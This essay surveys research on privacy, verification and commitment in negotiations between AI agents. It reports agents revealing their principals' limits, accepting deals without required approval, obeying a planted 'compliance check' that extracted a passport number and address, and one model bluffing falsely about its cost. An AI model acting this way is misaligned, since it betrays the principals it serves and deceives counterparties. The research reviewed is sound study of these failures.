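Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, describe two drawbacks of proving facts one at a time. First, a buyer may not know which facts to ask about. Someone shopping for a forklift might be satisfied by proof that the seller's product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, even if the product is an elephant. Second, a single fact can be a valuable secret. In the Second World War, just learning that a rival had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered other programs away from dead ends.

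The first drawback matters little for a price limit, since the seller is interested in only one number. The second is serious, because any deal reveals something about that number.

### What the price reveals

Suppose the two agents compute a price together, using cryptography or a secure enclave, so that neither side sees anything except the result. They use the midpoint rule described earlier, with *v* for the buyer's value and *c* for the seller's cost:

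*p* = (*v* + *c*)/2.

The seller knows her own cost, so she can work out the buyer's value from the price, as *v* = 2*p* − *c*. If her cost is 0.4 and the price is 0.5, his value must be 0.6. Hiding the calculation from her therefore doesn't keep his value private. The buyer can work out her cost in the same way.

The agents could instead fix the price at 0.5 in advance, so that a sale reveals only that the buyer's value is at least 0.5 and the seller's cost is at most 0.5. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.55 would then miss a worthwhile sale. Any fixed price rules out some worthwhile sales, because the value and cost can both be above it or both be below it. If value and cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of 0.5 allows half of the worthwhile sales and secures 75% of the possible gains.

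A price drawn at random between *c* and *v* does better. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and each side gets half of the gain on average. The seller learns for certain only that the buyer's value is at least the price, but she can still make a good guess at it. If her cost is 0.4 and the price is 0.5, his value is more likely to be just above 0.5 than near 1, because a value near 1 would usually have produced a higher price. There is an even chance that it is below about 0.64. Repeated sales reveal more. If his value is 0.6 and her cost stays at 0.4, the highest of ten random prices will average about 0.58.

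A refusal also reveals information. A seller with a cost of 0.4 who is told "no deal" learns that the buyer's value is no higher than 0.4. If she could report a false cost and try again after each refusal, she could start near 1 and lower her reported cost in small steps until a sale went through at a price just below his value. To prevent this, the agents would need hard evidence of her cost or a limit on the number of attempts.

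### What the offers reveal

Most negotiators exchange offers instead of computing a price in one step, and each offer is a clue to what they want to keep private. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the insurer from learning the budget directly. But the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if the increases kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017, close to her budget.

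Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with private limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Three standard machine-learning programs learned to predict the limit from the course of the negotiation. Their predictions were within $300 of the true limit, or 5% of the full range, in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that close in about 10% of cases.

Rani then added random noise to the agent's offers, with the most noise in the early rounds. The programs' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%. Negotiations took about 43% longer, and the share that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90%. A program that adapted to the noise did only slightly better than one that did not (34.1% against 32.5%).

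The simulation probably made the original agent's limit too easy to infer, because the agent followed a fixed formula whose last possible offer was that limit. However, the programs could only watch, while a real counterparty could choose its own offers to reveal the limit or combine clues from several negotiations. Rani also proves a privacy guarantee, but it assumes that a public ceiling caps the agent's offers. In the simulation, the private limit capped them, so the guarantee does not cover the agents that Rani tested.

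### An enclave that erases failed deals

An inventor has a harder problem, because the secret is the thing for sale. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. An inventor who expects this does not disclose the idea, so no sale takes place.

Stephenson and colleagues propose that an inventor's agent and a buyer's agent meet in a secure enclave, where the inventor's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole invention. If both accept a price, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it erases everything. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 to the inventor alone. Without the enclave, the inventor gets 40 and the buyer gets nothing. With it, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the buyer gets 30.

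Someone might break into the enclave, so Stephenson and colleagues would divide the secret among enclaves run by different companies. Stealing it would then require several of the companies to collude, which is unprofitable if each company's expected share of the proceeds is smaller than its expected penalty. With five companies, three of which must collude, a 4.4% chance of detection and a penalty of $7.5 billion each, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about $1 billion. If the invention is worth more, the inventor reveals only part of it.

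Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the threshold is sensitive to them. They assume that a larger conspiracy is much easier to detect. If each company's breach instead carried an independent risk of detection, the threshold would fall to about $340 million. The threshold is also proportional to the penalty, so companies that stood to lose only $75 million each could protect secrets worth up to about $10 million. The calculation covers theft by the companies, not attacks by outsiders who find a flaw in the chips.

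The agents might also make mistakes. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses. If it offers too much, the buyer's agent's budget limits the loss. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that both sides still gain from the enclave despite quite large errors, but the gain can become very small. In their example, the invention's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer's agent can err by up to twice the highest price it should ever pay. If the invention is worth nothing without the buyer, the right price is half its value. Half of all deals then fail, and the buyer's expected gain drops from 0.25 to about 0.02.

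The enclave protects a price limit less well than it protects an invention. It can erase the conversation after a failed negotiation, but both principals still learn that the negotiation failed. After a successful one, they learn the price, and under the midpoint rule each could use it to calculate the other's limit.

### How agents respond to evidence of safety

The enclave is useful only if the agents inside it speak freely, but a language model cannot observe what machine it is running on. It has access only to its prompt and the results of any tools it uses. Bottazzi and Park (2026) describe in *Security awareness in LLM agents* how they first added confidential talks of this kind to Diplomacy, a strategy board game, with language models as the players. They expected stronger alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

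They then ran a simpler test. A model acting for an inventor received a buyer's request for full technical details and wrote a single reply. Ten models each did this five times for every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, making 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table shows the average score for all ten models and for three of them.

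| What the agent learned | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt says there is no enclave | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| Prompt says there is an enclave | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| Same claim, and the attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| Same claim, and the attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

A bare claim in the prompt raised average disclosure by nearly half, and a passing attestation added very little to that. The effect of the passing attestation varied widely across models. It raised disclosure in seven and lowered it in three, including GPT-4o, which disclosed almost nothing. A failed attestation lowered disclosure in all ten, but GPT-5.2 still disclosed a good deal, and it disclosed more when its prompt warned that outsiders might see its messages.

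Bottazzi and Park used no real enclave and supplied the attestation results as prepared text, so the experiment measured how models react to evidence, not whether the evidence was sound. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten sellers. A low score does not prove that a model doubted the enclave, because the prompt told every agent to weigh progress toward a deal against the risk of a leak, and some may have been cautious for that reason.

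An owner could have an ordinary program, rather than the model, check the attestation and withhold the confidential files from the model until the check passes. This would prevent disclosure in an unsafe environment, but it would not make a cautious model share information freely in a safe one.

### Agents that give the limit away

An agent may disclose its principal's preferences even when the principal forbids it. Liu tested 17 open models in 1,435 negotiations each against a scripted counterpart. If the agent revealed its principal's limit, the script offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer. Liu scored each deal from 0, for terms at the limit, to 1, for the best terms available to an agent that respected its duties.

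A simple rule-based agent that revealed no confidential information averaged 0.70, but adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced the average to 0.00. Liu then added such a sentence to the first message of two language models. The score fell by about 0.3 in negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the sentence and in which the model had not already revealed the limit.

These losses depend on the script, which exploits a known limit perfectly. Liu acknowledges that the models in the grocery experiment often failed to do this. The scores therefore show the loss from disclosure against a bargainer that takes full advantage of it.

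Depending on the model, agents revealed their principal's limit unprompted in 2% to 80% of negotiations. One agent asked a broadband company for a $165 credit but threatened a formal complaint if it could not get at least $145. The company gave it $145. Agents could use a turn to consult their principals, yet they accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

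Some of the other side's messages contained planted instructions. One was presented as an automated compliance check that required AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. If agents routinely proved facts about themselves on request, fake requests like this would be harder to spot.

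Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no significant difference. More elaborate instructions, borrowed from an earlier benchmark, reduced breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. A program that checked the agent's binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorized deals but did not prevent disclosure, because it did not read the messages. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may disclose less.

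A principal could also leave the true limit out of the prompt, give the agent a target price, and have a separate program block any deal beyond the limit. The agent could not then reveal the limit, because it would not have it. But a counterparty that inspected the prompt would not find the limit either, so the principal would give up the kind of evidence that the transparency argument depends on.

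### Proving restraint

Another approach keeps the buyer's limit private and instead has the seller prove how she sets her prices. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an agent and set its rules in advance. The seller's agent uses data to estimate what the good is worth to the buyer, and the buyer's agent makes its own estimate.

Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of the good's estimated value, and the buyer insists on keeping at least 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at 10 and asks 8. The buyer's agent estimates it at 9 and will pay no more than 7.2, so there is no sale. The rules are identical, but the agents disagree about the value, so a proof that the seller followed hers would not help.

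The seller could prove what her data showed. This might persuade the buyer that the good is worth more than he thought, but it could also justify a higher price. Or she could prove that her agent followed the promised rule, which would protect the buyer from a hidden markup without requiring him to reveal his value. In Xie's model, a protocol could measure how far an offer exceeds the buyer's limit without showing the seller the limit. But if she quotes different prices for different data, her price reveals what the data showed.

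In the one-offer example, the seller could prove that her agent will never ask more than 6. Every buyer would then accept without having to prove anything. But she would earn 6 instead of 7, so she needs another reason to accept that limit. Xie finds one in repeat business, since a buyer who sees an excessive offer may deal with the seller less often afterwards, even if he rejected that offer. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

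Xie also argues that such proofs could make both principals less defensive. In a numerical example, without proof, the seller lets her agent charge more when the buyer seems willing to pay, and the buyer tells his agent to insist on keeping 25% of the estimated value. With proof, the seller restricts her agent to the lower price, and the buyer asks for only 5%. The seller's payoff, including the value of future business, rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. But the buyer's choice between 25% and 5% depends on payoff differences of less than 0.005, so the example shows only that the change is possible. Xie offers no experimental evidence that it would be common.

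Publishing her pricing rule might also expose the seller's secrets, such as her costs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how she could commit to a rule and run it without revealing it or relying on a mediator. Zero-knowledge proofs let the buyer check in advance that the rule gives him the promised incentives, for example that he cannot gain by lying, and check afterwards that the outcome followed from the rule. But the buyer still sees each price he pays, and after enough purchases he could work out much of the rule.

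## Why full information may still not bring agreement

Suppose two agents each know their own goals, have genuine evidence that is easy to check, and are allowed by their principals to disclose everything. Two of the causes of conflict that Clifton lists would remain, the inability to commit and miscoordination. The agents may therefore still not reach an efficient deal, as the last premise of the transparency argument says they will.

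### Promises that a party will want to break

In the earlier example, war destroys a fifth of the prize. Two equally matched states each expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer an equal split to war. But suppose both know that one of them will soon be able to win 90% of the time, and that it could then reopen any settlement before either had got much use out of its share. The stronger state would then accept no less than the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 it could expect from war, leaving its rival at most 0.28. The rival does better to attack now, when it can expect 0.4, even though neither state has misjudged anything. With these figures, the rival prefers an early war whenever the growing state's chance of winning will pass 75%.

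The growing state could prevent this war by binding itself to the equal split. Clifton also suggests that the state could commit to staying weak or to compensating its rival. Honestly disclosing its present intentions wouldn't be enough, because its interests will change as it grows.

Clifton's other example is a holy site that two countries cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have nothing and could still expect to gain something by fighting. Unless something binds the loser to honor the draw, the draw does not settle the dispute.

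Some goals leave little room for a deal. Suppose the two equal states are spiteful, and each subtracts half of what the other receives from the value of its own share. Each would refuse any share below about 0.47, so the splits that both prefer to war would shrink from the range 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. If each minded the other's gain as much as it valued its own, no split would be better than war for both, so by their own values war would no longer be inefficient. Full disclosure would reveal the spite but not remove it. Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely, but notes that rewarding agents in training for outdoing their opponents could push them toward it.

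### Which efficient deal?

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. Any split that uses the whole 100 is ex post efficient, whether 90–10 or 50–50, so the agents can know everything about each other's values and still have no reason to settle on one split over another. The folk theorem for conditional disclosure does not resolve this, because it identifies the deals that agents could support but not which one they would choose.

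DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. Their demands then add up to 120% of the resource, and in the simplest case they both get nothing.

This can happen even if both agents choose sensibly. Suppose each agent either binds itself to demand 60 or stays flexible. Two flexible agents split evenly, a flexible agent accepts the 40 that a bound one leaves it, and two bound agents get nothing. If the chance that the other agent binds is *p*, an agent expects

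- 60 × (1 − *p*) from binding, and
- 50 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* from staying flexible.

An agent does better by binding if *p*, the probability that the other agent binds, is below 1/5. The game has two efficient equilibria, in each of which one agent binds and the other gives way, but each agent prefers the one where it binds. If nothing distinguishes the agents, each binds a fifth of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so both bind in 4% of cases. If the demand is 80 instead of 60, each binds 60% of the time, both bind in 36% of cases, and the average payoff falls from 48 to 32.

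An agent could instead promise to drop its demand if the other agent's demand turned out to be incompatible. DiGiovanni explains that this may not help, because if the other side can see that an agent will back down, it can exploit this by demanding more. Each agent may therefore decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

### When better commitment makes things worse

If each AI could see the other's commitment immediately, the second to commit would see the first's demand for 60 and take the remaining 40, so nothing would be lost. But the first to commit would get 60, so both would have a reason to hurry.

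A variation on the game above shows how small gains in credibility could worsen conflict, as Clifton warned. Suppose the demand is 80 and an attempt to bind sometimes fails, which leaves the agent flexible. If attempts never succeed, the agents always split evenly and lose nothing. If attempts succeed 30% of the time, both agents try, and they clash in 9% of cases. At 60%, they clash in 36% of cases. The clash rate then stays at 36% as binding becomes more reliable, because the agents try less often.

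If the agents could also see each other's commitments immediately, and took turns, the clashes would stop. The danger is therefore greatest if AI systems learn to make binding commitments long before they learn to check each other's.

### Making failure cheaper

Agents that can't agree on a split might still agree to limit the damage if they fail. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how they bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it for players who submit programs. There, the change is a rule that turns each program into a new one, and some player must sometimes do better as a result.

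For example, two states could make the same demands as before but agree to honor the result of a simulated war if talks fail. This agreement replaces only the fighting, whereas the lottery in the earlier territorial dispute replaced country 1's offer, which is why country 1 might have refused it.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) works through a case that needs no simulation. Two countries dispute part of a seaway and choose at the same time whether to claim it by announcement or by sending their navies. If one country controlled the whole seaway, including the other's waters, it would get 8 and the other would get −1. That total of 7 is higher than in any outcome of the dispute, but neither country dares to claim the whole seaway alone, because international outrage would reduce its payoff by 10. Nor can they agree on which of them should have it.

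They can still do better than the dispute. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a slip of paper, and both commit in advance to the outcome that each combination of slips will produce.

| Choices | Payoffs in the dispute | Payoffs from the slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

If one country writes "navy" and the other "announce", they draw lots for the whole seaway, and the country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of winning. The draw is worth 5 to that country and 2 to the other. If both write "navy", a fair coin toss decides between war and joint control, and the toss is worth −4 to each. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, but their own rule, 0.6 times the old payoff plus 2, gives −4.) The payoffs from the slips are a rescaled version of the payoffs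 in the dispute, so neither country has a reason to write anything except what it would have done. Whatever they would have done, neither ends up worse off than it would have been without the slips.

This argument assumes that players never choose an action that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in scale. Anyone can check afterwards whether the countries kept to the result, so courts or reputation could enforce it without the countries reading each other's minds or code. But the countries clash as often as before, and half of the clashes still end in war.

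### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that works by changing what an agent cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

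Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models and tested them on 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against this. They then compared several methods:

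- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that the model responded to both kinds of threat in the same way
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and answered the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the model's ordinary responses much better than the prompt did, and the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the comparison may not hold for current models. It also left out the hardest requirement, which is convincing Alice that the agent cares about burned money as much as about advertising. Bob would need the kind of evidence about an agent's dispositions that is hardest to supply.

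### Why agents might decline

A safe Pareto improvement benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each agent has to want to adopt it, and there may be several to choose from. Two countries that both prefer a lottery to war could still disagree about the odds, which would leave them with another bargaining problem.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton get around part of this in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. They construct strategies that each agent has reason to adopt by itself. If all agents adopt them, each gets at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least.

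The guarantee's value depends on how bad conflict is. In the division of 100, the efficient deal that an agent likes least gives it nothing. If both agents demand 60, they also get nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help. If each also lost 50 in the clash, the guarantee would prevent that loss. It protects agents from outcomes worse than surrender, such as mutual annihilation, but not from ordinary bargaining failures.

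The result also requires that the agents know one another's payoffs, commit independently, and can verify each other's strategies perfectly. No agent may believe that the others will bargain harder because it has adopted the new strategy. DiGiovanni later reported unpublished work suggesting that the agents might not need to commit independently. But he wrote that one of the original algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and other agents could exploit this.

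The worry about harder bargaining is serious. If the agents in the game with demands of 60 arrange for a clash to leave each of them 20 instead of nothing, binding becomes less risky, so each agent binds a third of the time instead of a fifth. Clashes rise from 4% to 11% of cases, and each agent's average payoff falls from 48 to 46.7. The arrangement would help both agents if they still bound a fifth of the time, but it leaves both worse off because they bind more often. DiGiovanni therefore expects an agent to join only if joining does not lead the other to raise its demands. One way to state this condition, which he calls participation independence, is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to join.

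### Exact values in trade

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when their prompts include information about other agents' values. The experiments used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market, mostly with copies of one model on every side. There were three levels of information. At the lowest, an agent's prompt gave only its own values. The middle level added a coarse fact, such as which goods the other agent preferred, and the highest gave everyone's exact values.

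The table shows the percentage of the largest possible total gain that some of the models achieved.

| Market | Model | Coarse fact | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
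| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

In the trade market, two agents swapped two goods without money. For example, under the market's rules, agent A could have three units of X and one of Y, and value each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B could have one X and three Y, and value each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A gives three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, which is the largest possible total. If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can tell that B would gain from one-for-one swaps. If A knows B's exact values, it can also tell that B would give three Y for a single X. In that trade, A would gain 120 instead of 30, but B would gain only 80, and the total would fall from 300 to 200.

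Several models used the information this way. When B had the greater opportunity, copies of GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63 with the coarse fact. B's gain rose by 11.1 points and A's fell by 22.5. But GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers and still achieved higher totals. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both sides gained from exact values in every group of markets. These models had done less well with coarse facts, and exact values helped them find better swaps.

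The lower totals don't prove that the agents missed a deal. Swapping one X for three Y is ex post efficient, because no other swap would leave both agents better off. Without money, A cannot take a larger share without shrinking the total, so some of the fall for GPT-6 Sol may come from a change in who gained.

### Exact values in bargaining and auctions

In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller negotiated over one item. A sale always created the same total gain, so the information could affect only whether they agreed and how they divided the gain. The coarse fact was that some price would benefit both of them.

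With a limit of two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the gains when they had only the coarse fact and 97.3% when they knew the buyer's value. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Both full-information results are close to what theory predicts for a proposer who knows the other side's limit.

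Exact values also produced more agreements. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, but the division became much less even. Erdogan and colleagues use a score that is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. Among GPT-5.1's agreements, this score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to about 94–6. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Exact values therefore helped if judged by efficiency alone. But for most models, longer conversations made the division more even, and with six messages seven of the ten models scored better overall with exact values.

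The auctions give the clearest evidence against the fifth premise. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking, and the rules matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. A matched pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Disclosing exact values lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. The bids still matched the right buyers and sellers, and the matched pairs could have secured over 99% of the possible gains, but some didn't trade because they demanded too good a price from each other.

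Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. Each can see that there is 50 to divide and tries for 60% of it. The seller asks 60 and the buyer bids 50, so there is no sale. The two demands for 60% clash as before, but here without a commitment device. With exact values, the sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and the buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The losses were concentrated in markets where every worthwhile sale offered a large gain. Pairing different models did not remove the problem, as all six pairings of four of the models did 4.9 to 14.6 points worse with exact values.

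### When exact values helped

The result reversed in more complicated trades. With ten goods, exchanging everything each side had in abundance achieved only 43% to 72% of the possible gains, so the agents needed to know more to find the best swap. Knowing exact values improved each model's best proposal and the final outcome for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

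Who receives the information may matter too. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model act as a mediator, told to maximize the total gain. It proposed one swap, which the other two could privately accept or reject. Given exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum in the same two-good markets where direct negotiators did better with coarse facts. The researchers also changed the proposer's goal and the negotiation rules, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Still, the result favors designs in which agents disclose their values to a sealed program that looks for a good deal, instead of to each other.

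Talk can replace some disclosure. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's trading gains rose by 30.6 points if the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they knew everything.

One negotiation shows what disclosure could prevent. A GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6 faced a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4, and each knew only its own figure. The seller told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private notes showed a profit of 2.6 at that price. The buyer concluded that the cost was slightly above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused, and they missed a sale that would have benefited both. If the buyer had known the seller's cost, the bluff would have failed.

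The experiment is a limited test of transparent agents. The researchers put true values in the prompts, so no agent had to prove anything, decide whether to disclose, or judge whether to believe the other side. The comparisons in the table are also between partial and full disclosure, since a ranking or a confirmation that a deal exists is a fact that someone would have to prove. They therefore suggest that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure, but are weaker evidence on whether full disclosure beats secrecy.

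The models ran at a low reasoning setting, in markets the researchers selected. The trading prompt told agents to maximize their own gain and stated that equal gains were not an objective, which may have encouraged hard bargaining. The reported confidence intervals cover differences between markets, but not variation in a model's answers when it replays the same market.

### Checking the service but not the motive

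In an earlier experiment, agents could verify one fact but still had to guess another. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the expert knows what the consumer needs and the consumer does not. Each market had four experts and four consumers, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10. A major treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a minor one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A consumer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

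Under one rule, which Erlei calls verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they had received, so an expert could not charge for a major treatment and provide a minor one. In theory, competing experts then charge 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. They earn 1 on either, so they have no reason to provide the wrong one, and consumers expect to gain 5.

In the simulations, consumers stayed out of all 160 markets with verifiability, as they did with no rule at all, and each group of four ended up with 6.4 in total instead of the 24 available. Most experts set prices that made the minor treatment more profitable. In a later run with human consumers, for example, the model charged 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, earning 2 and 1 respectively. A consumer who expected always to get the minor treatment would gain 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying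 out. But the consumer agents also avoided experts who were instructed to maximize everyone's total payoff and had no reason to cheat at the prices they set.

Evidence about the treatment had failed, but when Erlei made experts liable for solving the problem, every consumer bought and the markets achieved the full 24. The agents may have been too suspicious, since about two-thirds of human consumers approached human experts under verifiability. The simulations also used a single model from 2024, which faced each situation only once.

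Under verifiability, consumers still lacked full information because they didn't know the expert's diagnosis or goal. In another experiment, Erlei let human experts delegate to a language model and choose its goal. When consumers could see the chosen goal, many experts chose to maximize the total payoff and drew customers away from selfish experts, and the markets became very efficient even with no other rule. When the goals were hidden, the gains disappeared. Disclosing an agent's goal helped a great deal in these markets, where experts competed for customers and the researchers guaranteed that the displayed goal matched the agent's instructions.
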